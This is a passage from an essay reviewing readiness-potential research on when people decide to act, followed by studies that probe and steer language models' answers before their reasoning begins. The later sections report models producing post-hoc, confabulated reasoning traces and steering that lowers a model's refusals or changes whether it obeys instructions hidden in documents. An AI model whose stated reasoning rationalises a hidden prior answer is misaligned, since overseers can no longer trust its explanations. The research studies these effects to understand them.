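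Schurger and colleagues think this is why slow potentials have worked poorly in devices meant to detect when a user wants to move. They also note that the same selection affects Fried's single-neuron classifier.

The false-alarm rate is hard to measure because the readiness potential is so faint in any single recording. The 2021 review explains that a ramp without a movement may be a real readiness potential that failed to start a movement, or noise that looks like a readiness potential. Travers and colleagues (2020) searched continuous recordings for matches to the averaged potential. The review objects that such a search will always find matches in slowly changing noise, whether or not the signal is there.

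Researchers can also record people who wait in the same way but don't move. In one experiment, 15 participants looked at photographs of nature. In some trials they pressed a button to go on to the next picture, and in others the picture changed by itself after a delay drawn from that person's own waiting times. The usual ramp appeared before the presses, starting between half a second and a little over a second beforehand, depending on how the researchers measured it. But a classifier comparing the two kinds of trial did little better than chance until about a tenth of a second before the press. When the researchers compared the period just before a press with an earlier part of the same trials, the classifier succeeded a second or two sooner. It also did so on simulated noise that contained no early signal.

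I find this the most direct evidence against reading the early ramp as a commitment, though it does not rule out an early commitment in individual neurons that scalp electrodes can't detect. Participants in both conditions were also waiting for a picture to change, so the comparison removes any activity caused by that waiting.

### The case for preparation

Several findings fit the older interpretation, that the readiness potential reflects a process that plans movements, but they probably fit the noise account too. The potential is strongest over the brain's motor areas, its last part shifts towards the side opposite the moving hand, and it is weaker in people with Parkinson's disease. Noise accumulating in the same motor areas would probably have the same location and be affected by the same diseases. Some experiments have also found readiness potentials before decisions that involved no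 movement, which neither account easily explains.

A better argument comes from the differences between trials. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, had people wait for a target to appear on a screen. In one condition they could skip the wait whenever they liked, and in the other they skipped when told to. Brain recordings from different trials became more alike as a skip approached, more so when participants had chosen the moment themselves. This looks like a consistent process that starts each time someone is about to act.

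The accumulator could reproduce the result only with the added assumption that its input becomes less noisy before a self-chosen action. The 2021 review argues that a fall in variability before an event is no more proof of intentional preparation than a rise in the average is. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the noise would fall. If something reduces the noise *because* the person is going to act, then the added assumption has put preparation back into the model. If the noise falls by chance and this makes action more likely, the decision can still come late, as the model proposes. The experiment doesn't show which happens.

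Other evidence for preparation comes from two studies described in the review, which interrupted participants and found the readiness potential more often when they said they had been intending or preparing to move. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) suspected that this link came from a few trials in which people could no longer stop themselves from moving. They told participants to hold still when they heard a tone, played it at random times, and then asked whether they had been preparing to move. Some participants pressed the button anyway within 200 milliseconds of the tone, and the researchers analysed those trials separately.

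In data from 20 people, the negative drift before the tone appeared only in trials where participants had failed to stop. It was no larger when people said they had been preparing than when they said they had not. When the researchers put the failed stops back among the "preparing" trials, the apparent link between the drift and reported preparation returned. Reported preparation did coincide with a drop in faster brain rhythms over the motor cortex shortly before the tone. So preparation may well be real and measurable, but the early readiness potential seems to be a poor indicator of it.

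### Rival accounts, 2021 to 2026

The 2021 review divides the field into early-decision accounts, in which the brain decides when the readiness potential begins, and late-decision accounts, in which it decides when activity crosses a threshold shortly before the movement. The review favours a late decision, mainly because it explains more with fewer assumptions. An early-decision account has to explain why the brain would wait up to a second or more after deciding, why the delay varies so much, and why people report deciding so late. If the decision comes late, people are reporting its time fairly accurately. A late decision also fits the finding that the pathway from the motor cortex to the spinal cord becomes more excitable only in the last 100 milliseconds before the muscle contracts.

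Accumulated noise is only one possible explanation for a late decision. People might rehearse the movement from time to time, until a rehearsal coincides with an upward fluctuation and triggers the movement. Or slow waves in the brain's electrical activity might make movement easier during their negative phase, so that movements tend to occur then. Either mechanism would produce a ramp in the average. The person contributes more to the timing in the rehearsal explanation, which may matter to philosophers who dislike the idea that noise determines when someone acts.

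The 2012 accumulator model used noise that is independent from one moment to the next, although the brain's noise is correlated over long periods. Schurger (2018) therefore explored a version with correlated input noise in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*. In 2024 Gavenas and colleagues simulated a network of spiking neurons in which slow ramps arose by themselves about two seconds before a threshold crossing. The simulation implied that neurons that ramp together should fire in a correlated way even before the ramp, and the team found this in recordings from the human medial frontal cortex. Uri Maoz, quoted by Medical Xpress (2024), took the work as a warning to researchers who assume they have found a causal mechanism when they may have only a correlation.

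Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, who also worked on the scanner study with Soon, are less convinced by the noisy accumulator in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (2023). Gavenas and colleagues summarise the objection as a lack of evidence *specific* to that model, because other models fit the same data. In a linear ballistic accumulator, for example, activity climbs steadily at a rate that varies randomly between trials, and the person moves when it reaches the threshold. This model can also reproduce the shape of the potential and the spread of waiting times.

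The two models differ in when the outcome is settled. In a ballistic accumulator, the rate of climb fixes the time of the movement. If the threshold is 1, a climb of 0.1 per second leads to movement after ten seconds, and a climb of 0.2 per second after five. An observer who could measure the rate at the start of the climb could therefore predict when the movement would come. In the noisy accumulator, measuring the present level of activity is not enough to predict when it will cross the threshold. A ballistic climb would thus restore something close to Libet's picture, in which the outcome is settled early and without awareness.

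The interruption test offers some evidence against a steady climb. If activity climbed steadily through each trial, it would be closer to the threshold later on, and fast responses to clicks would come mostly from late clicks. Schurger and colleagues found no such tendency, although a null result from 13 people is not strong evidence. The computer modelling in the 2025 probe study also favoured the noisy accumulator. Schurger co-wrote that study and helped develop the original model, so an independent test would be welcome.

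Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the readiness potential. Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani (2025), in *Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to decision states*, call the debate between early and late decisions ongoing. *The performance of mind* (2026) gives a third reading, in which a conscious intention precedes the potential and guides its build-up, and only awareness of the movement's exact timing comes late. Clinical researchers often keep the traditional label without arguing for it. For instance, *Anxiety disorders alter cognitive-motor integration during visuomotor adaptation and retention* (2026) treats the readiness potential as early preparatory activity.

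I think the late-decision account better explains the early part of the potential, but the 2012 accumulator model is one of several plausible mechanisms. Recordings from inside the brain could distinguish between these explanations if they include ramps that don't end in movement and researchers can follow single trials. Even then, the answer would be about movements whose timing doesn't matter to anyone. According to the 2021 review, the potential may be more prominent before arbitrary choices than before choices made for reasons. Researchers have examined this by letting people decide where real donations go.

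## Consequential choices and last-moment cancellation

Libet asked people to move without a reason, partly because he thought that nothing outside the person should determine a free act. But the acts people praise or blame one another for usually have reasons and consequences. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) recorded the brain activity of the same people making both kinds of choice, which they called deliberate and arbitrary. A deliberate choice could send 1,000 dollars to one charity instead of another, while an arbitrary choice had no effect on the donations.

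### Choosing where the money goes

The researchers recruited 20 people from Caltech and the surrounding community, all active supporters of social causes. Participants first rated how much they would like each of 50 real non-profit organisations to receive 1,000 dollars. Some organisations were uncontroversial, such as a cancer research institute, while others took a side on gun control or abortion. In each of the 360 trials that followed, two causes appeared on a screen and the participant pressed a key with the left or right index finger.

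In deliberate blocks, the key press picked the organisation that might receive the money. One choice from each block went into a lottery, which paid the winning organisation 20 dollars, and one participant's winning organisation received a further 1,000 dollars. In arbitrary blocks, both organisations on the screen went into the lottery and would share any money equally, whichever key the participant pressed. The researchers showed participants a signed commitment to donate and promised to send them the receipts. Both conditions used the same displays, the same keys and the same instruction to press as soon as participants had decided.

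If people cared where the money went, they should have taken longer to choose between two causes they had rated almost equally. In deliberate trials, they took 2.52 seconds when the ratings were one point apart (hard trials) and 2.13 seconds when they were at least four points apart (easy trials). In arbitrary trials, they took about one second either way. Their deliberate choices matched their earlier ratings in 99 per cent of easy trials and 83 per cent of hard ones. Their arbitrary choices matched in 54 and 49 per cent, where chance was 50. They did about as well on occasional memory questions in arbitrary trials as in deliberate ones, so they had still read the causes.

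The researchers excluded two participants from the analysis, one because of a poor recording and one because of very slow responses. In the remaining 18, a clear readiness potential preceded arbitrary choices, but the researchers could not detect one before deliberate choices. Over the last second before the key press, the average slope of the signal was almost seven times as steep in arbitrary trials as in deliberate ones. In individual analyses, 14 participants had a significant downward slope before arbitrary choices and five had one before deliberate choices.

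It is less certain that the potential was absent before deliberate choices, rather than just much weaker. Maoz and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. By convention, a value above 3 is substantial evidence for an effect and one below a third is substantial evidence against it. The values for the size of the potential before deliberate choices were inconclusive, at 0.47 and 0.97. Measuring the potential against a baseline closer to the movement gave 0.332, just below a third. The slopes gave stronger evidence of absence, at 0.09 for hard choices and 0.31 for easy ones. Maoz and colleagues think the potential was absent, but add that their argument against generalising from Libet holds even if it was only greatly reduced.

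Deliberate choices took more than twice as long as arbitrary ones, which might have affected the signal. The researchers therefore compared each person's faster deliberate trials with their slower arbitrary trials. This reduced the average gap to 230 milliseconds, but the difference in the readiness potential remained. The hand-specific lateralised readiness potential did not differ between the conditions, so participants apparently prepared the key press in the same way whether or not the choice mattered. If the readiness potential simply reflected preparation to move, it should have appeared in both conditions.

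*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* argues that participants in deliberate trials were making decisions rather than merely responding to the preferred cause as a cue. If they had only been responding to a cue, they would have been equally fast and consistent on easy and hard choices. The paper adds that nobody could have memorised a response to each of the 1,225 possible pairs.

### A second place to decide

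To explain the result, the team extended the accumulator model so that a decision could finish in either of two brain regions. In the supplementary motor area, which lies under the electrode, two accumulators, one for each key, gather mostly noise. In an unspecified "Region X", two others gather the values of the two causes. Deliberate decisions finish in Region X and arbitrary ones in the supplementary motor area. The first accumulator to reach its threshold in the region for that type of trial determines which key is pressed and when.

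The two pairs differ in their fitted pushes and noise. For easy deliberate choices, the push was 0.23 towards the higher-rated cause and 0.06 towards the other, with a leak of 0.52, a threshold of 0.3 and noise of 0.08. Without noise, activity for the preferred cause would cross the threshold after about 2.2 seconds, close to the average response time, while activity for the other cause would level off at 0.12 and never cross. For easy arbitrary choices, the pushes were almost equal, at 0.24 and 0.21, and the noise was 0.22. Without noise, the first crossing would again take about two seconds, but participants pressed after one. In the model, this happens because the larger noise pushes one of the accumulators over the threshold early.

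In arbitrary trials, aligning recordings to the key press also aligns them to a threshold crossing in the motor area, so their average shows the familiar ramp. In deliberate trials, the crossing occurs in Region X, while motor-area activity is at whatever level it has reached, so the average shows only a slight slope.

This matches the measurements, but much of the match comes from the team's choice to give the motor area no threshold in deliberate trials, which amounts to assuming that the decision happens elsewhere. The team acknowledges that other models would predict the same result as long as deliberate decisions finish independently of the motor area. The modelling therefore shows that the noise account is compatible with the missing potential, but not that the account is correct.

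A deliberate choice could still have an unconscious precursor even without a readiness potential. Maoz and colleagues expect some brain activity to precede every choice, since denying this would imply dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the brain. That activity might occur in regions that represent value and not show up at this electrode. The experiment also can't establish whether consciousness contributes more to deliberate choices. The researchers did not ask participants when they became aware of deciding, partly because watching a clock can itself change the readiness potential.

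### Conflicting results

A larger experiment found a difference in the opposite direction. Pech, Caspar and colleagues, including Maoz, tested 50 people in *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (2025). Participants chose between two options that added virtual paint to coloured buckets. Filling a bucket earned them money, except in the arbitrary condition, where the buckets were worth nothing. The readiness potential was stronger before rewarded choices than before arbitrary ones, which the team had not expected.

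As in the charity experiment, the difficulty of the choice seemed to make little difference to the potential, though the evidence for this was modest. Pech and colleagues compared the slope and average size of the potential for easy and hard rewarded choices. Two of the four Bayes factors were 3.16 and 3.97, and the other two were around 2.

Pech and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result conflicts with the earlier one. Their participants earned money for themselves, squeezed a handgrip instead of pressing a key, and had to wait at least a second before responding. The wait may matter a good deal, because someone who sees within a second which option pays more still has to choose when to squeeze, which is much like Libet's task. The response times are consistent with this. Easy rewarded choices took 2.37 seconds and arbitrary ones 2.32, whereas in the charity experiment deliberate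 choices took more than twice as long as arbitrary ones.

Some of the increase in the readiness potential may also have come from the force of the squeeze rather than from the deliberation before it. Participants squeezed harder when there was a reward, and Pech and colleagues cite earlier work in which people had a larger readiness potential when a task demanded more effort.

Pech and colleagues review three other studies that found no significant difference. In one, participants played a game either to save an animated whale or with no goal. In another, they made moral judgements, some of which they falsely believed would be used in real criminal trials. The third compared a bungee jump into a 192-metre drop with a one-metre jump, apparently in only two people. Pech and colleagues note that the statistics in these studies could not distinguish a real similarity from a lack of data.

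A readiness potential can precede an act that someone has a reason to perform. Participants who skipped waits in the experiment by Khalighinejad and colleagues knew that the session would last an hour, so they would lose points by waiting too long. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* takes the potential before these skips as a sign that Libet's finding might extend to acts done for reasons. But the participants had little reason to skip at one second rather than the next. Likewise, a bungee jump is a serious decision, but the exact moment when the person steps off may matter little. Perhaps the potential depends more on whether the *moment* of acting is arbitrary than on how much the choice matters. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied the two separately.

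The safest conclusion is that a readiness potential before an arbitrary act is not evidence that the same signal precedes a reasoned one. Researchers can extend Libet's argument to reasoned choices only if they find an early signal before those choices and show that it reflects a decision.

### Stopping a movement already under preparation

Even for arbitrary movements, Libet's argument would be stronger if a movement had to follow once the readiness potential had begun. *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015) tested this by having people play against a computer that tried to predict their movements. Ten participants won a point if they pressed a floor button with their foot while a light on a screen was green, and lost one if they pressed after it had turned red. As *Free Will and Neuroscience* explains, they could press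 whenever they wanted after about two seconds. The research group also describes the experiment in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*.

In the first stage, the light turned red at random times, and the researchers used the brain recordings to train a classifier to predict presses. In the next two stages, the classifier ran on the live recording, and the computer turned the light red when the classifier predicted a movement. Electrodes on the calf showed when the muscle became active. Participants pressed before the light turned red in about two-thirds of trials in the first stage, but in only one-third in the next two.

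When the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, participants rarely moved, even though the readiness potential usually begins well before that point. With a later red light, they could no longer avoid starting to move, although they could sometimes stop before the foot pressed the button. This change was gradual, and most of the red lights that failed to prevent a press came after the muscle was active.

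When a red light was followed by no movement, the participant may have cancelled a press or the classifier may have raised a false alarm. Such trials were about as common in the first stage, when the red light was random, as in the later stages, so counting them doesn't help distinguish the two explanations. The researchers looked for real cancellations in two other ways.

In 40 per cent of the trials in the later stages, the computer recorded its prediction without turning the light red, and the trial continued until the participant pressed. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the movement, so the classifier could detect activity that early. The near absence of movements after early red lights therefore suggests that participants had stopped in time. The researchers also found a drop in certain brain rhythms in the ambiguous trials, but not before the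 random red lights of the first stage. This drop accompanies preparation for movement and has a different source from the readiness potential. At least some of the ambiguous trials were therefore probably cancelled movements, though it is unclear how many.

So people can still reverse preparation at a late stage, at least when they know that a stop signal may come. This is evidence against the view that the start of the readiness potential launches the movement irrevocably. It is compatible with both an early decision and a late one, since a person might decide early and then change course on seeing the light. A movement may even be certain to happen unless something interferes, and still be easy to stop. We can't tell from the silent trials whether the movement was certain in this sense, because they all continued until a press.

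The 200 milliseconds also include the time it takes to see the red light and react to it, so the brain may commit to the movement later than this figure suggests. *Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time* reports that Matsuhashi and Hallett, who also interrupted people with a signal, put the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds before the movement.

This matters for Libet's proposed conscious veto because estimates of W time range from about 200 to about 120 milliseconds before movement. If a self-generated veto took as long as stopping at a red light, awareness would often come too late for it. But a person who changes their mind doesn't have to wait for a light, so the experiment leaves Libet's veto possible. It doesn't show that the veto exists, because the signal to stop came from outside, and a self-generated veto might itself begin unconsciously.

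The point of no return also varies from trial to trial, and it may be impossible to tell in a single trial whether it has passed. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* therefore warns against letting machines carry out critical actions as soon as they detect early brain signals. Such a machine would act slightly faster than its user, but the user would lose the chance to reconsider.

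## Reading a model's answer before its reasoning begins

The classifier that Soon and colleagues trained on brain scans predicted people's choices only a little better than chance. Similar classifiers do far better on language models. On some tasks they predict a model's final answer almost perfectly from its activity just before it writes the first word of its reasoning. Researchers can also alter that activity and see whether the answer changes.

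### Building a probe

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These were instruction-tuned models, trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (someone at the bombardment of Iwo Jima speaks into an iPhone), whether an everyday action is appropriate, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement about three objects follows from a description of their order. Every prompt contained four worked examples with reasoning and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the model's activity at that last colon.

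The activity at one layer is a list of a thousand or more numbers, which we can treat as a vector $\mathbf{x}$. To build a probe, Cox and colleagues sorted 500 training questions by the answer the model eventually gave, averaged the vectors in each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}.$$

The result, called a difference of means, points from the average activity before a "no" towards the average activity before a "yes". For a new question, the probe's score is the cosine of the angle between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{w}$, so the score rises as the two vectors get closer in direction. The researchers shuffled which answer was option A and which was option B, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

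They then tested the probe on 500 other questions and reported its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model went on to answer "yes" has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it went on to answer "no", counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Task | AUC before reasoning, lowest and highest of five models | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning |
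|---|---|---|
| Appropriate actions | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 1.2 points |
| Sport | 0.808 to 0.961 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 9.7 points |

On the two tasks where reasoning hardly helped on average, nine of the ten model-task pairs had an AUC of at least 0.99. Cox and colleagues say the values on logical deduction are low because the models work out those answers in the trace, which leaves less to read before it begins.

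The comparison between tasks supports this, but the comparison between models on logical deduction doesn't. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the highest AUC on that task, while Gemma 2 2B had the lowest AUC and was right about 62 per cent of the time with or without reasoning. Many of the smaller model's answers may have been close to guesses, which no probe could predict, so a low AUC may only mean that the answers vary at random.

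### How settled an answer must be to give an AUC of 0.99

A probe can have a high AUC even when no answer is settled before the reasoning begins. Suppose half of all prompts lead to "yes" 90 per cent of the time and the other half lead to "yes" 10 per cent of the time. A probe that detects this leaning perfectly gives every prompt in the first half the same high score and every prompt in the second half the same low score. Nine in ten "yes" answers come from the first half, and nine in ten "no" answers come from the second. If we pick one "yes" and one "no" at random, the probe scores the "yes" higher with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and ties them with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. But at a tolerance of 0.05, no answer is settled at the start, because one trace in ten goes against the leaning.

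An AUC of 0.99 is harder to explain this way, because it would require a 99-to-1 split, and the answers would then be settled or very nearly settled.

Other mixtures allow a little more uncertainty. Suppose that a share $m$ of the prompts are coin flips and the rest are settled, half on each answer. A perfect probe ranks the coin flips in the middle and can misorder only pairs of them. Its AUC is $1 - m^2/2$, so a value of 0.99 allows 14 per cent of the prompts to be coin flips. The results on anachronisms and appropriate actions are therefore good evidence that most answers were settled, or nearly so, before the reasoning began. They are weaker evidence about any single answer, especially because the analysis includes only one recorded answer per question.

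Those were easy questions with short traces. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, measured leanings directly by drawing ten responses to each prompt from four reasoning models. The prompts tested behaviours such as refusing a dubious request, obeying an instruction hidden in a document, or siding with a user who was in the wrong. Between 23 and 88 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the behaviour, produced both outcomes across the ten responses.

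Kortukov and colleagues go too far in concluding that, for the remaining prompts, the model effectively decides before reasoning and that one can view the trace as a rationalisation. Ten unanimous responses are compatible with a true probability of that response as low as 72 per cent (the lower end of the 95 per cent Wilson interval). Even a fully settled answer can depend on the trace, as in the earlier multiplication example.

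A probe can have a mediocre AUC even when the outcome is already fixed. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) added a hint to multiple-choice questions and tried to predict, before any reasoning, whether the model would switch to the hinted answer. Their probes had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.82. But their models always generated the most probable next token, so each prompt fixed the answer and a perfect probe would have scored 1. The shortfall comes from the probe or from the difficulty of the task, since the probe also has to detect what the model would have answered without the hint.

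### A decision or an impression of the question

The probe on anachronisms must have detected something about the model's choice, and not only whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima. Gemma 2 2B was right on 77 per cent of the anachronism questions. A probe that detected only the correct answer would mispredict the model's answer whenever the model was wrong, and would score around 0.8. The probe scored 0.997, so it must also have predicted most of the model's mistakes.

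A graded impression of how odd the sentence looks could do this, if the model answers according to that impression. Cox and colleagues interpret their probes in much the same way. When they looked up which words in the model's vocabulary the directions correspond to, they found general concepts such as "impossible" instead of "yes" or "A". They are willing to call such a concept the "pre-committed answer" when an observer could infer the answer from it. That seems a loose use of "committed", since we would not usually say that a juror had already voted just because their first impression of the defendant predicted the verdict very well.

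One way to separate the model's own state from the content of the text is to have a second model read the same text. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) did this for ten algebra questions in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*. They trained probes to predict, at each token of an answer by Llama 3.2 3B, how likely each final answer still was. Probes on Llama's own activity had an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.19 for probes on the activity of Gemma 2 2B as it read Llama's text. Always predicting the most likely answer gave an error of 0.85. Most of the information the probes needed was therefore available to another model reading the text, and Llama's own activity added a smaller amount. The same comparison on Cox's questions would show how much of an AUC of 0.99 depends on the answering model's own activity.

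### Steering towards the other answer

A signal can predict an answer without helping to cause it. To test for a causal role, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the model's activity while it wrote:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}.$$

They did this at the layer where the probe worked best and at every token $t$ after the prompt. A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no", and they tried strengths up to 20. They used questions the model had answered correctly and counted how often the answer flipped.

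Any large enough push might make a model answer at random, which would flip half its answers to yes-or-no questions. For comparison, they therefore tried pushes of the same length in random directions at right angles to $\mathbf{w}$. The share of answers these flipped levelled off at around half. Pushes along the probe's direction flipped more in every model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, mainly because random pushes affected them less.

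The traces changed along with the answers. In one example about Lionel Messi, the unsteered model stated a true premise and answered correctly. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that follows from that. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning that a false premise supports the answer. In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion did not follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on the stall, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

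They argue that an invented premise which fits the new answer is a sign of intact reasoning, since a broken model would be unlikely to produce false premises that fit so well. The invented premises do seem purposeful, but they were not the most common result. The researchers drew 200 classifications at random to check the consistency of the model that classified the traces. It had labelled 47 traces as confabulation, 40 as true premises with a conclusion that did not follow, and 108 as hallucination, where a premise was false and the conclusion also did not follow from the premises. When it classified the same traces again, it gave the same label 81.5 per cent of the time.

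### Deciding whether to use a tool

The models in that experiment were not trained to reason at length. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied two models that were trained to do so, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and gave them a different kind of choice. Each model received a user's request and a list of tools, such as a weather service, and had to decide whether to call one. The requests came from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, and included some that none of the available tools could meet.

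A probe on the model's activity before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The probe uses activity from a fixed point after the prompt, so it avoids the alignment problem in the studies of human choices. Its predictions agreed more than 80 per cent of the time with those of a second probe at the end of the reasoning, and the second probe's predictions matched the model's decisions almost perfectly.

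The AUC dipped in between, at about 5 per cent of the way through the trace. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that thinking may introduce uncertainty. But the dip could also reflect irrelevant variation between traces, which makes a single probe less accurate. Before reasoning starts, all traces are at the same point in the template, whereas at 5 per cent each is in the middle of a different sentence. The dip alone can't show whether the models became less decided.

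The researchers then steered with a difference of means computed from the activity before reasoning. They added it in cases where the model had not called a tool and subtracted it in cases where it had, with 100 cases for each combination. These are the shares of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting, with the reasoning switched on:

| Model | Added, When2Call | Added, BFCL | Subtracted, When2Call | Subtracted, BFCL |
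|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62% | 53% | 49% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 21% | 79% | 11% | 58% |

As a control, the researchers steered with a direction of similar size that separates true from false statements in an unrelated logic task. This flipped no decisions, so the effect is specific to the tool-call direction.

Many traces defended the induced choice. When a user said "play baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play songs. With the direction added, its trace mentioned the same mismatch but raised the possibility that the user might mean the available tool, and the model set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the steered traces with the originals. On When2Call, they agreed on a label for 58 cases in which Qwen3-4B switched to calling a tool. They labeled 53 of these as relying on invented facts, values or user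 intentions, and the other five as acknowledging an obstacle and then dismissing it.

When the direction was subtracted, the model hesitated more often than it made things up. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model called the search tool after five sentences. The steered model wrote nearly three times as much, including doubts about whether it also needed the state, and ended by asking the user for more details. Steering did not always change the decision. Asked for the weather in Quintana Roo, the steered model made the same tool call as the unsteered model, but after a trace more than three times as long.

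### When the steering acts

These experiments show that the directions affect what the models do, but not that the models had decided before they reasoned, because neither experiment confined the change to the activity before reasoning. Cox and colleagues pushed at every token after the prompt, including those that state the answer. They acknowledge that part of the effect may be a direct bias on the final answer, and that testing this would require stopping the push before the answer begins. Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed while the model processed the prompt and also while it wrote.

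In the limes case, the reasoning stayed correct while the answer changed. Cox and colleagues cite such traces as evidence against the idea that steering works by changing the reasoning, but a push that acts only on the final "yes" or "no" would produce the same result. In the case of the invented basketball player, the push may instead have changed the premise from which the model then reasoned. Neither explanation requires the model to have made a decision at the colon, before its reasoning began.

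Users can switch off Qwen3-4B's reasoning, so steering can be tested with and without a trace. Adding the direction on When2Call flipped 62 per cent of decisions with reasoning on and 29 per cent with it off. Steering worked better with reasoning on in all four comparisons at the strongest setting. If the trace merely reported a decision that steering had already reversed, switching reasoning off should make little difference. Part of the effect may therefore depend on the trace, although a longer response also gives steering more tokens to act on.

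The flips may mean that the outcome was still open. Zur and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 3B at successive points in its answers to four questions and found that steering worked best while the model was still uncertain. On a problem about the price of a book, they could steer it towards "3% profit" until it wrote "loss", after which their success fell almost to zero. Four questions is a very small sample, and stronger steering might have worked later too. But if the pattern holds generally, the ease with which Esakkiraja and colleagues reversed tool calls fits an early leaning better than a finished decision.

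The method also did poorly when Cox and colleagues tried it on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The AUC before reasoning exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task steering had a negligible effect compared with random directions. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes the answer depend more on the trace and less on the early direction. The model's design may also explain the result. GPT-OSS 20B sends each token through only some of its parts, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering tests because they thought such models need a different technique. They found, however, that its tool calls were highly predictable before reasoning. So a reasoning model's leaning can be detected before it reasons, but how much that leaning controls the outcome remains unclear.

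### Overriding a readable answer

Changing the trace tests its role more directly. For each model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. On the anachronisms task, only 2 to 14 per cent of the answers changed. They take this as evidence that the models form their answers before the reasoning. The result shows that the models could answer without a trace, but they may still use one when they have it, just as a person who can do a sum in their head may still work from what they have on paper.

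Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with a false version. GPT-5 made small edits to each model's own trace, such as a negation or a swapped word, so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The false traces flipped 52 to 78 per cent of answers on anachronisms, depending on the model, but only 10 to 38 per cent on appropriate actions, even though the probes had predicted the answers almost perfectly on both tasks. The AUC is evidently a poor guide to how well an answer will withstand contrary text. They describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", which means that later reasons can defeat it.

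This is compatible with the answers having been settled, because whether an answer is settled depends only on the continuations a model would write itself, and the models would rarely have written those false traces. A model may also treat a finished trace differently from one it is writing. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that two Qwen 2.5 models solving school mathematics problems relied on their steps while generating them, but mostly copied the stated answer when given a completed solution. GPT-5's edits left no stated answer to copy, so copying can't explain the flips, but the models may still have treated the edited traces differently from ones they were writing.

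Kortukov and colleagues avoided the problem by using only text that the model had proposed. At each step they drew several candidate sentences from the model, used a probe to estimate where each would lead, and kept the one that most favoured the outcome they wanted. A version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning normally complied with 70 per cent of the requests in a test of refusals. Selecting sentences for refusal lowered this to 29 per cent, and selecting for compliance raised it to 90. The researchers did not directly alter the model's internal activity, so the whole effect must have come through the text. The effect was much smaller in some other cases. Qwen3-14B normally followed hidden instructions 79 per cent of the time, and selecting against this lowered the rate only to 73.

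A model's early leaning can also change during an ordinary trace. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but 194 of 210 responses recommended walking. Instead of a probe, Jo used a second language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. In five of six responses that ended in "drive", the second model still gave "walk" as the answer immediately before Qwen3-8B answered. Jo takes this as tentative evidence that long reasoning sometimes overrides a default. However, Qwen3-8B was about to write "drive" at that point, so the second model may have detected the habitual association between short distances and walking rather than the upcoming answer. The second model's accuracy also depended heavily on how it was questioned. On responses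 that ended in "walk", it identified the answer from the answer's own tokens in 11 of 16 cases when asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 when asked openly what Qwen3-8B would say.

A model's explanation may not be readable in advance, even when its answer is. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined cases where a model's explanation named the wrong type of intervention, and measured how often a probe's predictions matched the type named. For the original model, they matched 26 per cent of the time before reasoning and 40 per cent at the end, which suggests that the explanation took shape during reasoning. A version trained for faithful explanations showed a similar rise, from 29 to 39 per cent. For a version trained only for accuracy, the figure was 51 per cent at both points.

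## When the answer stops changing during a reasoning trace

A model's early leaning can change while it writes, so a probe that reads its activity before the first word can't show when the answer stops changing. To find that point, researchers usually repeat forced answering throughout the trace. They cut the trace at many points, and at each one they close the reasoning, add the opening characters of an answer and let the model complete it to record how its answer changes.

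### Forced answers and the last switch

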